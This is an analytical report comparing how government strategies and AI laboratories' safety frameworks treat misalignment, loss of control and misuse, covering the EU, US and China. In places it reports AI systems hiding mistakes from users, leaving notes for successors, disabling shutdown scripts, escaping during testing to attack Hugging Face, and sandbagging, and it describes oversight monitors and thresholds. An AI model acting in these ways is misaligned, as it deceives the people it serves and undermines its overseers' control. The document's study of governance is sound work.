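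On misuse, the EU's first growth plan scores 1 and the AI Act scores 4. On loss of control, the scores are 0 and 4. The Commission wrote its 2025 plans after the AI Act had entered into force, so its officials knew about the danger and had already assigned it to another document. The same could be true of China's AI Plus policy, which appeared three weeks before the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. A 0 in a growth plan is therefore weak evidence that a government is unconcerned.

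The scores for catastrophic risk require similar caution. The Code's safety chapter requires companies to prepare for attacks with weapons of mass destruction and for models that resist shutdown, but it does not use the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction". A search for those terms would rank it below the Bletchley Declaration, which uses "catastrophic" but imposes no obligations.

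## What do AI laboratories' own documents say, in the West and in China?

The leading Western AI developers publish lists of the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to use without extra protection. Most governments let the developers decide which abilities those are, and even the EU's Code of Practice lets each company set its own risk levels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each treat misalignment differently, but all three allow themselves to relax some safeguards if competitors are less careful. Chinese companies have signed general safety pledges, but the most detailed Chinese framework comes from a non-profit laboratory.

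### How a framework works

The policy analyst Holden Karnofsky called the conditional promises in laboratory safety frameworks "if-then commitments". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that people can agree on such promises without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive.

The section on cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows each step:

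1. **Choose the danger.** OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.
2. **Set thresholds.** A model reaches "High" if it can, for example, carry out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.
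3. **Test the model.** Staff run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can ask for deeper investigation.
4. **Apply safeguards.** At High, OpenAI must protect the model from theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before release. It also needs safeguards against misalignment before using the model widely inside the company. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.
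5. **Decide.** The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in 2026. In August it paused some work on Astra, an unreleased model, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that many research jobs would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI also introduced closer monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new system checks every token (a small unit of text) and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The system adds about 20% to computing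 costs.

The threshold led to a pause, but OpenAI had not worked out the Critical safeguards in advance. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, yet in August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework and already suspected that Astra had reached Critical. The process also depends on OpenAI judging its models correctly. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

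### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) with OpenAI's text of April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Has its own threshold | Not tracked separately, but safeguards apply once a model crosses certain other thresholds | Has its own lower-level threshold, in a category shared with AI research |
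| Misuse domains with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
| Highest threshold for AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers, or progress doubles in speed | AI research is fully automated, or progress is five times as fast as in 2024 | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI |
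| Main response at that threshold | Closer monitoring and outside review | A halt until safeguards are specified | Very strong security, and approval before release or high-risk internal use |

An AI system meets Anthropic's threshold for misalignment if people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive resources and some capacity for deception, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's immediate concern is that AI used inside AI companies could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

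However, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to describe the risk and its monitoring in regular Risk Reports. It also expects to follow the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

A model reaches Google's threshold when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google then assesses the risk periodically and may add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, which could count as either high-risk internal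 use or further development.

OpenAI lists resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in tests) among its subjects for research. It says that how self-replicating AI might cause severe harm is too poorly understood to track. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High in a tracked area, but a deceptive model with only modest skills in biology, hacking and AI research would not trigger this requirement.

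In September 2026 OpenAI published a separate procedure for disclosing misaligned behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes models that hid mistakes from users and left instructions for future versions of themselves. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in October 2025 a model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. The procedure is voluntary, and senior staff decide which incidents need further investigation.

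The documents also have surprising gaps on misuse. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its Mythos model showed hacking abilities before the White House issued its June 2026 order on that subject. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list, partly because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. It dropped persuasion altogether, while Google tracks manipulation but calls its threshold exploratory.

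All three frameworks score 4 on the five-step scale for misalignment, loss of control, misuse and catastrophic risk, because each ties thresholds to promised measures. These identical scores don't reflect the most important differences, which are in what each company must do after a model crosses a threshold.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All three companies treat faster AI research as a danger because it could produce other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Among government documents, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the recent American bills come closest to addressing this concern.

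Anthropic illustrates its test with a calculation. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined effect is equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, so progress has doubled in speed when one year brings an 81-fold increase, rather than 18-fold. The threshold also requires that automated research could plausibly account for much of the change.

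This is difficult to measure because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the threshold, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July. In November, Anthropic announced in its amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

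OpenAI's highest threshold is harder to reach than Anthropic's but has a stricter consequence. It applies if AI becomes a superhuman research scientist, or if a full generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. A company whose research had become three times as fast could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. If OpenAI crossed its threshold, it would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. If Anthropic crossed its own, it would have to keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and publish a Risk Report that at least one independent expert had reviewed.

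Google's first threshold applies when AI has substantially accelerated progress, and its second when AI can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. At the second threshold, Google recommends security level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, but stresses that the whole industry must adopt that level.

### Promises that depend on competitors

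Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. It argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

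Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. This promise does not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too.

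OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

The argument from competition is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. A terrorist can choose the least protected model, so one company's safeguards achieve less if another company has none. But a rival's carelessness does not make a laboratory's own model less likely to sabotage its training. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. Its list of factors for deciding whether a release would add to the risk of misuse includes the protections on other companies' models, but the matching list for misalignment does not.

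### Chinese frameworks and pledges

The closest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues explain that it has three tiers of risk separated by "yellow lines" and "red lines". A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

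The framework covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Developers should predict a model's abilities before training, test it before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. One red line for biology is a model making it easier to obtain and spread harmful agents, which the framework links to particular tests of biological knowledge. The framework scores 4 on the five-step scale for loss of control and misuse. But it is a template for other developers to adopt, so its thresholds have little effect unless companies choose to use them.

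In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, made broader promises when they signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them, including with "alignment checks". An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to prevent misuse in high-risk settings, and five more companies signed. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither version names a model ability that would require a company to stop.

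Chinese developers publish little about severe risks:

- **DeepSeek** has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but it did not release the results. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no strategy document from the company in 2025.
- **Alibaba** signed the 2024 pledge. Its employees and DeepSeek's also contributed to an article in *Science* that praised Chinese regulation for encouraging innovation and called for a single AI law.
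- **Z.ai**, formerly Zhipu AI, promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish a safety framework but had not done so by December 2025. One of its executives announced a "superalignment" project in 2024, but the Future of Life Institute found no official strategy.
- **Moonshot** has reported a misalignment incident, though only months after it happened, according to The Indian Express.

A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Companies outside China also leave gaps in what they publish. Eight of the 20 companies that made the Seoul promise had not published a framework by the end of 2025. A company may test more than it reveals, as DeepSeek seems to have done, but outsiders cannot check unpublished tests or learn from them.

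### Adding frameworks to China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues propose making safety frameworks compulsory in China by using a system that the government already has. In February 2025 the national emergency plan placed AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases on a list of dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides the response to emergencies into four phases, and the proposal assigns measures for AI to each:

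1. **Prevention and preparedness:** developers set capability thresholds and plan their safeguards.
2. **Monitoring and early warning:** they test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while computing providers look for AI systems copying themselves.
3. **Response and rescue:** they restrict access to a dangerous model and report the incident.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** they investigate what went wrong and change their policies.

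Safety frameworks would mainly serve the first two phases. Chinese companies must already register public AI services and pass a security assessment. The government could require a safety framework in the registration documents and add tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment.

This is more practical than waiting for a general AI law, but registration applies only when a company offers a service to the public, and a model might cause harm inside the laboratory before then. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, which would make the third phase much less effective and testing before release more important. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that frameworks work best for dangers that developers can foresee and measure, and that companies may report too little when they assess themselves.

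### What developers want governments to do

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed a slowdown in September 2026. That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* described the laws he wanted. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, allow outside tests and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Amodei also suggested a delay of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, so that evaluators had time to look for sabotage or deception before a flawed model influenced the next one.

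At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a different approach, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text; lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens.

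A shared measure would let laboratories compare models without revealing how they built them. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures a few days later but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that using it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. Such training can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without improving its text prediction, so a dangerous model could stay within the limit.

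Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for how its models should behave. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft puts human control before capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must let a task fail if the only way to finish it is to get around the rules. As with Yang Qingfeng's shutdown principle for superintelligence, the hard part is training a model to behave this way and checking that it does. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to apply a revised version from 2027.

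### What the laboratories leave out

The companies' frameworks are much more specific than the state roadmaps. None of the Chinese, American or European growth plans names a test result that would require a developer to stop, and none discusses an AI system interfering with the training of its successor. The companies can be more specific because they have the models and see the failures first.

But the laboratories have no complete plan for superintelligence either. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute examined seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. None had published a strategy for aligning or controlling advanced AI that included a numerical estimate of its chance of success. Google DeepMind's technical plan ran to about 80,000 words but excluded superintelligence, and the company called it "a roadmap rather than a solution". The lack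 of a control plan in China's 2049 report is therefore less unusual than it first appears, although the laboratories discuss the problem at length.

The frameworks also pay little attention to passive loss of control. Anthropic considers how much people rely on an AI system, but only because reliance would make sabotage more harmful. None of the three has a threshold for cases where people gradually stop supervising a system that works as intended.

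The largest omission in these documents is outside enforcement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer normally decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. An outside reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop a release. Google assigns decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Staff changes can also weaken a framework without any change to the text. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

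American states have begun to add some enforcement. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. These laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its own policy, but Zhang and colleagues note that California still lets developers set their own thresholds.

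### Do companies gain from writing the rules?

A company that writes its own rules can choose thresholds it expects to meet and change them when they become inconvenient. If governments then copy those rules into law, smaller competitors may struggle to afford compliance. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

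The companies' defenders can reply that legislators couldn't judge these rules until somebody had tried them. GovAI says the frameworks provided a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A public promise also makes it easier to notice when a company retreats, as Anthropic did when it abandoned its commitment to pause. Some of the proposals would restrict the companies that make them. Amodei, for example, would let the government block Anthropic's own training. Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs.

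This is a good reason to let companies draft the first rules, but a weak one for letting them judge their own compliance. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that the model falls just below a threshold. Anthropic itself writes that independent bodies should ultimately decide which developers must prove their systems safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough.

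## What have systematic comparisons of the documents found?

Researchers who have coded large collections of AI policy documents report little about misalignment or loss of control, partly because most had no category for either. They have also found more common ground between countries than the usual contrast between American, European and Chinese approaches suggests. Their results depend heavily on which documents they chose and which words they counted.

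### Chinese and American documents

The closest comparison of China and the United States is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the technical reports that developers publish with new models. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

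The researchers went through each document line by line and extracted 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, which they sorted by type of risk and by method of governing AI. They then graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject. Agreement was "strong" if most or all of the passages matched, "moderate" if they overlapped but with important differences, and "weak" if most pointed in different directions.

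| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
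| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The researchers put AI that acts autonomously, copies itself or evades oversight under "dangerous capabilities", together with weapons, hacking and mass persuasion, so the table does not list misalignment or loss of control separately. The category's grade of "moderate" combines very different results. Overlap was quite strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On autonomy, self-replication and evading control, the researchers found some Chinese concern but far more discussion in the American documents. The documents mentioned alignment mainly as something to test. The Chinese developer Baichuan, for example, reported alignment evaluations of its models but no tests for dangerous capabilities.

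China and the United States could mean different things when they named the same danger. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, and classed this as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order focused on how much AI would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing a list of questions and still help a skilled user with the harder steps.

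Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, five months before the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, and relied heavily on the Biden order that Trump later revoked. If they repeated the study now, they would find much more Chinese material on deception and resistance to shutdown.

### American federal documents

One large study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), did have a category for misalignment. It examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed, using scores that a language model had given each document for 24 risks. A document received the top score for a risk only if it described specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

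| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Harm from several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

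Federal documents mention misuse for attacks and weapons about three times as often as misalignment. The true ratio may be higher, because Hung and colleagues' appendix swaps the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories. If the language model used the swapped definitions, the correct count for weapons would be 160.

The category for lost agency includes people handing important decisions to AI, which is close to passive loss of control. Federal documents mention this more often than they mention AI systems with goals of their own, although researchers who write about loss of control usually focus on such systems.

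Federal institutions have had similar priorities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contrasts CAISI, the American testing centre, which focuses mainly on weapons and cybersecurity, with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, whose mandate includes loss of control. The count of 38 also predates the White House accord, the agencies' practices for control incidents and the latest bills in Congress, all of which address AI systems that act against instructions.

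### National strategies

Studies of national strategies usually focus on what governments want from AI, and their categories reflect this. Researchers sorted the plans in 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 into thirteen functions of the state, none of which was preventing a catastrophe. All 31 strategies covered training and attracting skilled people. Most covered ethics, research and regulation, and eight covered national security, which included military AI, border checks and cyber defence.

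At least one of the 31 governments did address the subject. In its 2021 strategy, which was in the sample, the British government said that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. A scheme that records what the state plans to do can easily miss a danger for which the state has no plan yet.

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, compared the most recent main strategies of 56 countries in 2026. They scored each one on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped countries with similar profiles, and the four clusters cut across the familiar blocs:

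- The United States shares a growth-oriented cluster with Britain and Australia, but also with Italy, Sweden, Brazil and Bangladesh.
- China is with India, Japan, Singapore and Estonia, in a cluster that stresses the economy and public services.
- France and Germany are with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, in a cluster with more emphasis on ethics and regulation.
- Finland, Jamaica, the United Arab Emirates and two others touch only lightly on all eight themes.

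The study of 31 strategies also grouped the United States, Britain and Ireland together, but it found that EU countries shared an emphasis on "control", meaning state regulation of AI. Antoine and Chalmers found EU members in all four clusters. The results may differ because governments changed their priorities between the studies, or because the studies compared different themes. Neither study measured how much governments worry about losing control of AI, so two countries such as China and India could share a cluster and still disagree completely on that question.

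In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) closely read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany as visions of the future, rather than scoring them. All four governments argued in much the same way that AI is an unstoppable historical change, that a country that falls behind will lose wealth and security, and that nobody knows exactly what will happen, so national leaders must take charge. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent, because if the change is unstoppable, it is hard to see what leaders could decide.

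The four governments differed in what they hoped AI would bring. French leaders presented it as a humanist project, and German leaders linked it to manufacturing and constitutional values. The Trump administration stressed free markets and American workers, while the Chinese government saw AI as a tool for maintaining social order. Bareis and Katzenbach's examples of the fears that leaders can invoke are mass unemployment and an arms race, and do not include AI that escapes control.

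Their finding is also relevant to China's 2049 technology report. Rui Ma inferred that its writers expect many powerful technologies to advance whatever anyone decides. That assumption is not distinctively Chinese if American, French and German officials were making similar arguments several years earlier.

### How the choice of words changes the ranking

Keyword counts are the easiest way to compare the documents, but they are easily misread. Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, counted ten keywords in official AI documents from several countries and international organisations. The figures show each keyword as a share of all the words in the country's text. China ranks above Japan on one keyword and below it on another.

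| Keyword | China | Japan | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "risk" | 0.046% | 0.230% | Japan, by five times |
| "safe" | 0.139% | 0.035% | China, by four times |

A search for "risk" would suggest that Japan was much more worried about AI, but a search for "safe" would suggest the opposite. The Chinese figures also seem to be based on very few words. They are all multiples of about 0.046%, which fits a text of roughly 2,160 words in which "safe" appears three times and "risk" only once, so one more mention of "risk" would double China's percentage for that word.

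Translation adds to the problem. If all three uses of "safe" in the Chinese text translate *anquan*, a translator who preferred "security" would have reduced that score to zero. Counting *anquan* in the original instead would overstate many Chinese documents' concern with AI safety, because the word has other meanings.

Synonyms cause the opposite error. A search for "loss of control" could miss the Biden order, which describes models that evade human control, and the American agencies' practices, which use the term "control incident". Common words also bring in irrelevant passages:

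- **Alignment:** Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, use the word for how well a government's goals fit its policies.
- **Control:** China's 2017 plan calls for an "intelligent monitoring and early warning and control system" for public safety. In that passage AI watches people, not the other way round.
- **Risk:** The word makes up 0.885% of the EU's AI Act, among the highest shares that Koundouri and colleagues found. But "high-risk" is the Act's legal term for uses such as recruitment software.

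### Which documents count, and who reads them

Koundouri and colleagues also report that none of the countries' official documents mentioned AGI. Britain's 2021 strategy did, in a passage on non-aligned AGI, but their account of British policy relies on later documents, including the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Their finding therefore probably reflects which documents they chose. Antoine and Chalmers, who used its 2025 Action Plan to represent the United States, acknowledge the same problem. They note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map.

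Mixing types of document can also make companies' views look like national ones. Of the 30 Chinese documents that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, 13 came from companies. Only three of the 14 American documents did, but they came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which write about dangerous capabilities in detail. American concern about AI's powers of persuasion, for example, came from the laboratories, not the Biden order. The study of federal documents counts a narrow bill the same as a major executive order.

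The strategies in the earlier study are also old. Of the 31, 17 date from 2019 and none is later than 2021, so all were written before ChatGPT was released and before most governments had begun to discuss frontier AI. They are useful evidence of early priorities but provide almost no information about how governments see the danger now.

Coding whole passages avoids many of the problems with keywords, but the results depend on the coder. Siddiqui and colleagues had two people grade each overlap separately and discuss their disagreements, but did not publish a measure of how often they agreed. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the 684 federal documents. The project's researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk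 Repository's *Risk Subdomain* page warns that the models tended to count a risk as covered wherever a text used the language of governance, so the true number of federal documents on misalignment may be even lower than 38.

Broad categories such as "dangerous capabilities" are another weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* recommends separating misuse from risks that arise within AI systems.

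### The main documents on one scale

The table below keeps that separation and uses the five-step scale. The column for misalignment or loss of control shows the higher of the two scores, and a dash marks an uncertain score.

| Document | Type | Misalignment or loss of control | Misuse | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2049 technology report (2025), from summaries | Outlook | 0 | 0 | 0 |
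| US, *Global Trends 2040* (2021) | Outlook | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| China, 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | Plan | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| US, AI Action Plan (2025) | Plan | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| UK, National AI Strategy (2021) | Plan | 1 | – | 1 |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Risk framework | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US, agencies' practices for control incidents (2026) | Risk framework | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EU, AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Law | 4 | 4 | 4 |
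| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Laboratory framework | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On misalignment or loss of control, the scores of documents of the same type differ by at most one step. Including the two Fudan University reports on superintelligence would weaken this pattern, because they are also outlooks and both score 3.

The AI Act's score of 4 for misalignment or loss of control is more accurate than a 1, because regulators read the Act's articles in light of a recital that mentions control and alignment, and the Code of Practice turns that recital into specific steps. A strict reader could still give the Act a 1 for naming the danger, because the articles that impose duties do not mention control or alignment.

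The Action Plan's score of 3 for catastrophic or existential risk is also debatable, because it comes entirely from measures against weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. If the column covered only existential risk, the plan would score 0, below *Global Trends 2040*. The broader column is fairer to the Action Plan, because screening orders for synthetic DNA could help prevent an engineered pandemic, whatever officials call the danger.

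## Why do the documents differ in emphasis?

The writers' job explains more of the difference in emphasis than their country does. A growth plan is meant to show what AI could achieve, while regulators have to plan for failures. This fits the main pattern in the scores, which is that documents of the same type usually score similarly across countries. Expectations about AGI, economic aims and rivalry between China and the United States explain some of the remaining differences, but the popular idea that the West fears technology while China builds it explains very little.

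Few writers say why they left a danger out, so most of the explanations come from outside observers.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Who gives this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the document | Growth plans omit loss of control in every country, and risk frameworks include it | Mostly outsiders |
| Expectations about AGI | Writers who expect AGI soon discuss losing control of it | A Chinese state think tank, about its own priorities |
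| Economic aims | Countries that are trying to catch up write least about risk | Governments state the aims; outsiders infer the effect on risk |
| Political system | Chinese officials present AI as governable and avoid alarming the public | Outsiders |
| Open or closed models | Governments play down risks that would justify stopping their own companies' releases | Developers explain why they publish models; outsiders infer the effect on policy |
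| Rivalry | Each side plays down a danger when caution would cost it its position | Officials and state media, mostly about the other side |
| Advisers | Governments that listen to safety researchers write more about misalignment | Outsiders |

### What the writers were asked to do

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and news media. They found that officials treat AI as a security issue in two ways. Some identify an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional measures, while others describe possible future harm with no particular enemy and recommend precautions. The choice seemed to depend on the agency's structure and mandate. For example, Biden's 2023 executive order mostly used the language of risk and regulation, while a State Department statement from 2024 took neither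 approach.

Misalignment may be easy to leave out partly because it involves no adversary. An agency that exists to fight adversaries knows what to do about a terrorist who wants a pathogen, but not necessarily about a misaligned model. However, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected government reports that already discussed AI in connection with security or risk, so their study cannot show why other officials ignored the subject.

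The evidence from China is more direct. Sheehan and Singer report that the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, names Huawei in its acknowledgements. Three months later, Huawei's research institute contributed to the 2049 report. Different employees may have worked on the two documents, but national attitudes cannot explain why the framework warns about loss of control and the 2049 report apparently does not.

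Shanghai AI Laboratory also contributed to the 2049 report. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would be a line at 45 degrees. So the report's contributors included people who had thought about AI safety.

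A document's purpose only partly explains its emphasis. Fudan University's two reports on superintelligence are also outlooks, yet they discuss loss of control at length. Governments also choose which documents to commission. British officials wanted a study of frontier AI risks in 2023 because they were about to host a summit on the subject, and this choice reflected their concern.

### How soon AGI might arrive

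The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, explained its priorities in a November 2025 report. It ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. The table is based on Concordia AI's summary.

| Priority | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks that already appear in current systems | Serious consequences and high likelihood |
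| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, but high likelihood and mature technology |
| Medium to low | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control | Very high severity, but low likelihood in the near term and immature technology |
| Low | Uses of AI that are still at the trial stage | Limited threat so far |

CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for AGI. But its method seems to count the immaturity of the technology twice, because that immaturity is a large part of why loss of control is unlikely soon. Multiplying severity by likelihood could give the opposite order. Suppose a data leak is certain to harm 1,000 people this year, while loss of control has a one in 1,000 chance of killing ten million. The expected number of victims would be 1,000 for the leak and 10,000 for loss of control.

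CAICT focused its tests on dangers that researchers can already measure. It examined 15 open-source coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Loss of control was harder to test at the time. Less than a year later, the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts, which weakens the argument for ranking loss of control low because the technology is immature.

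Writers who expect AGI soon do not always pay more attention to control, which suggests that expectations about AGI are not the main explanation. The 2049 report is a clear example, since it forecasts superintelligence without giving control more attention. Another is Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who called AGI inevitable in a September 2025 speech and predicted that a self-improving superintelligence would follow. In the transcript in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), an essay on Chinese technology culture, he mentions cures for diseases, new materials and interstellar travel, but no dangers.

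Some people who expect AGI much later are more worried. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has long predicted AGI for around 2045, according to Logogram. He co-wrote a paper on its security risks in 2021 and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. Expecting superintelligence makes people worry about control only if they also think control will be difficult.

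### Growth and catching up

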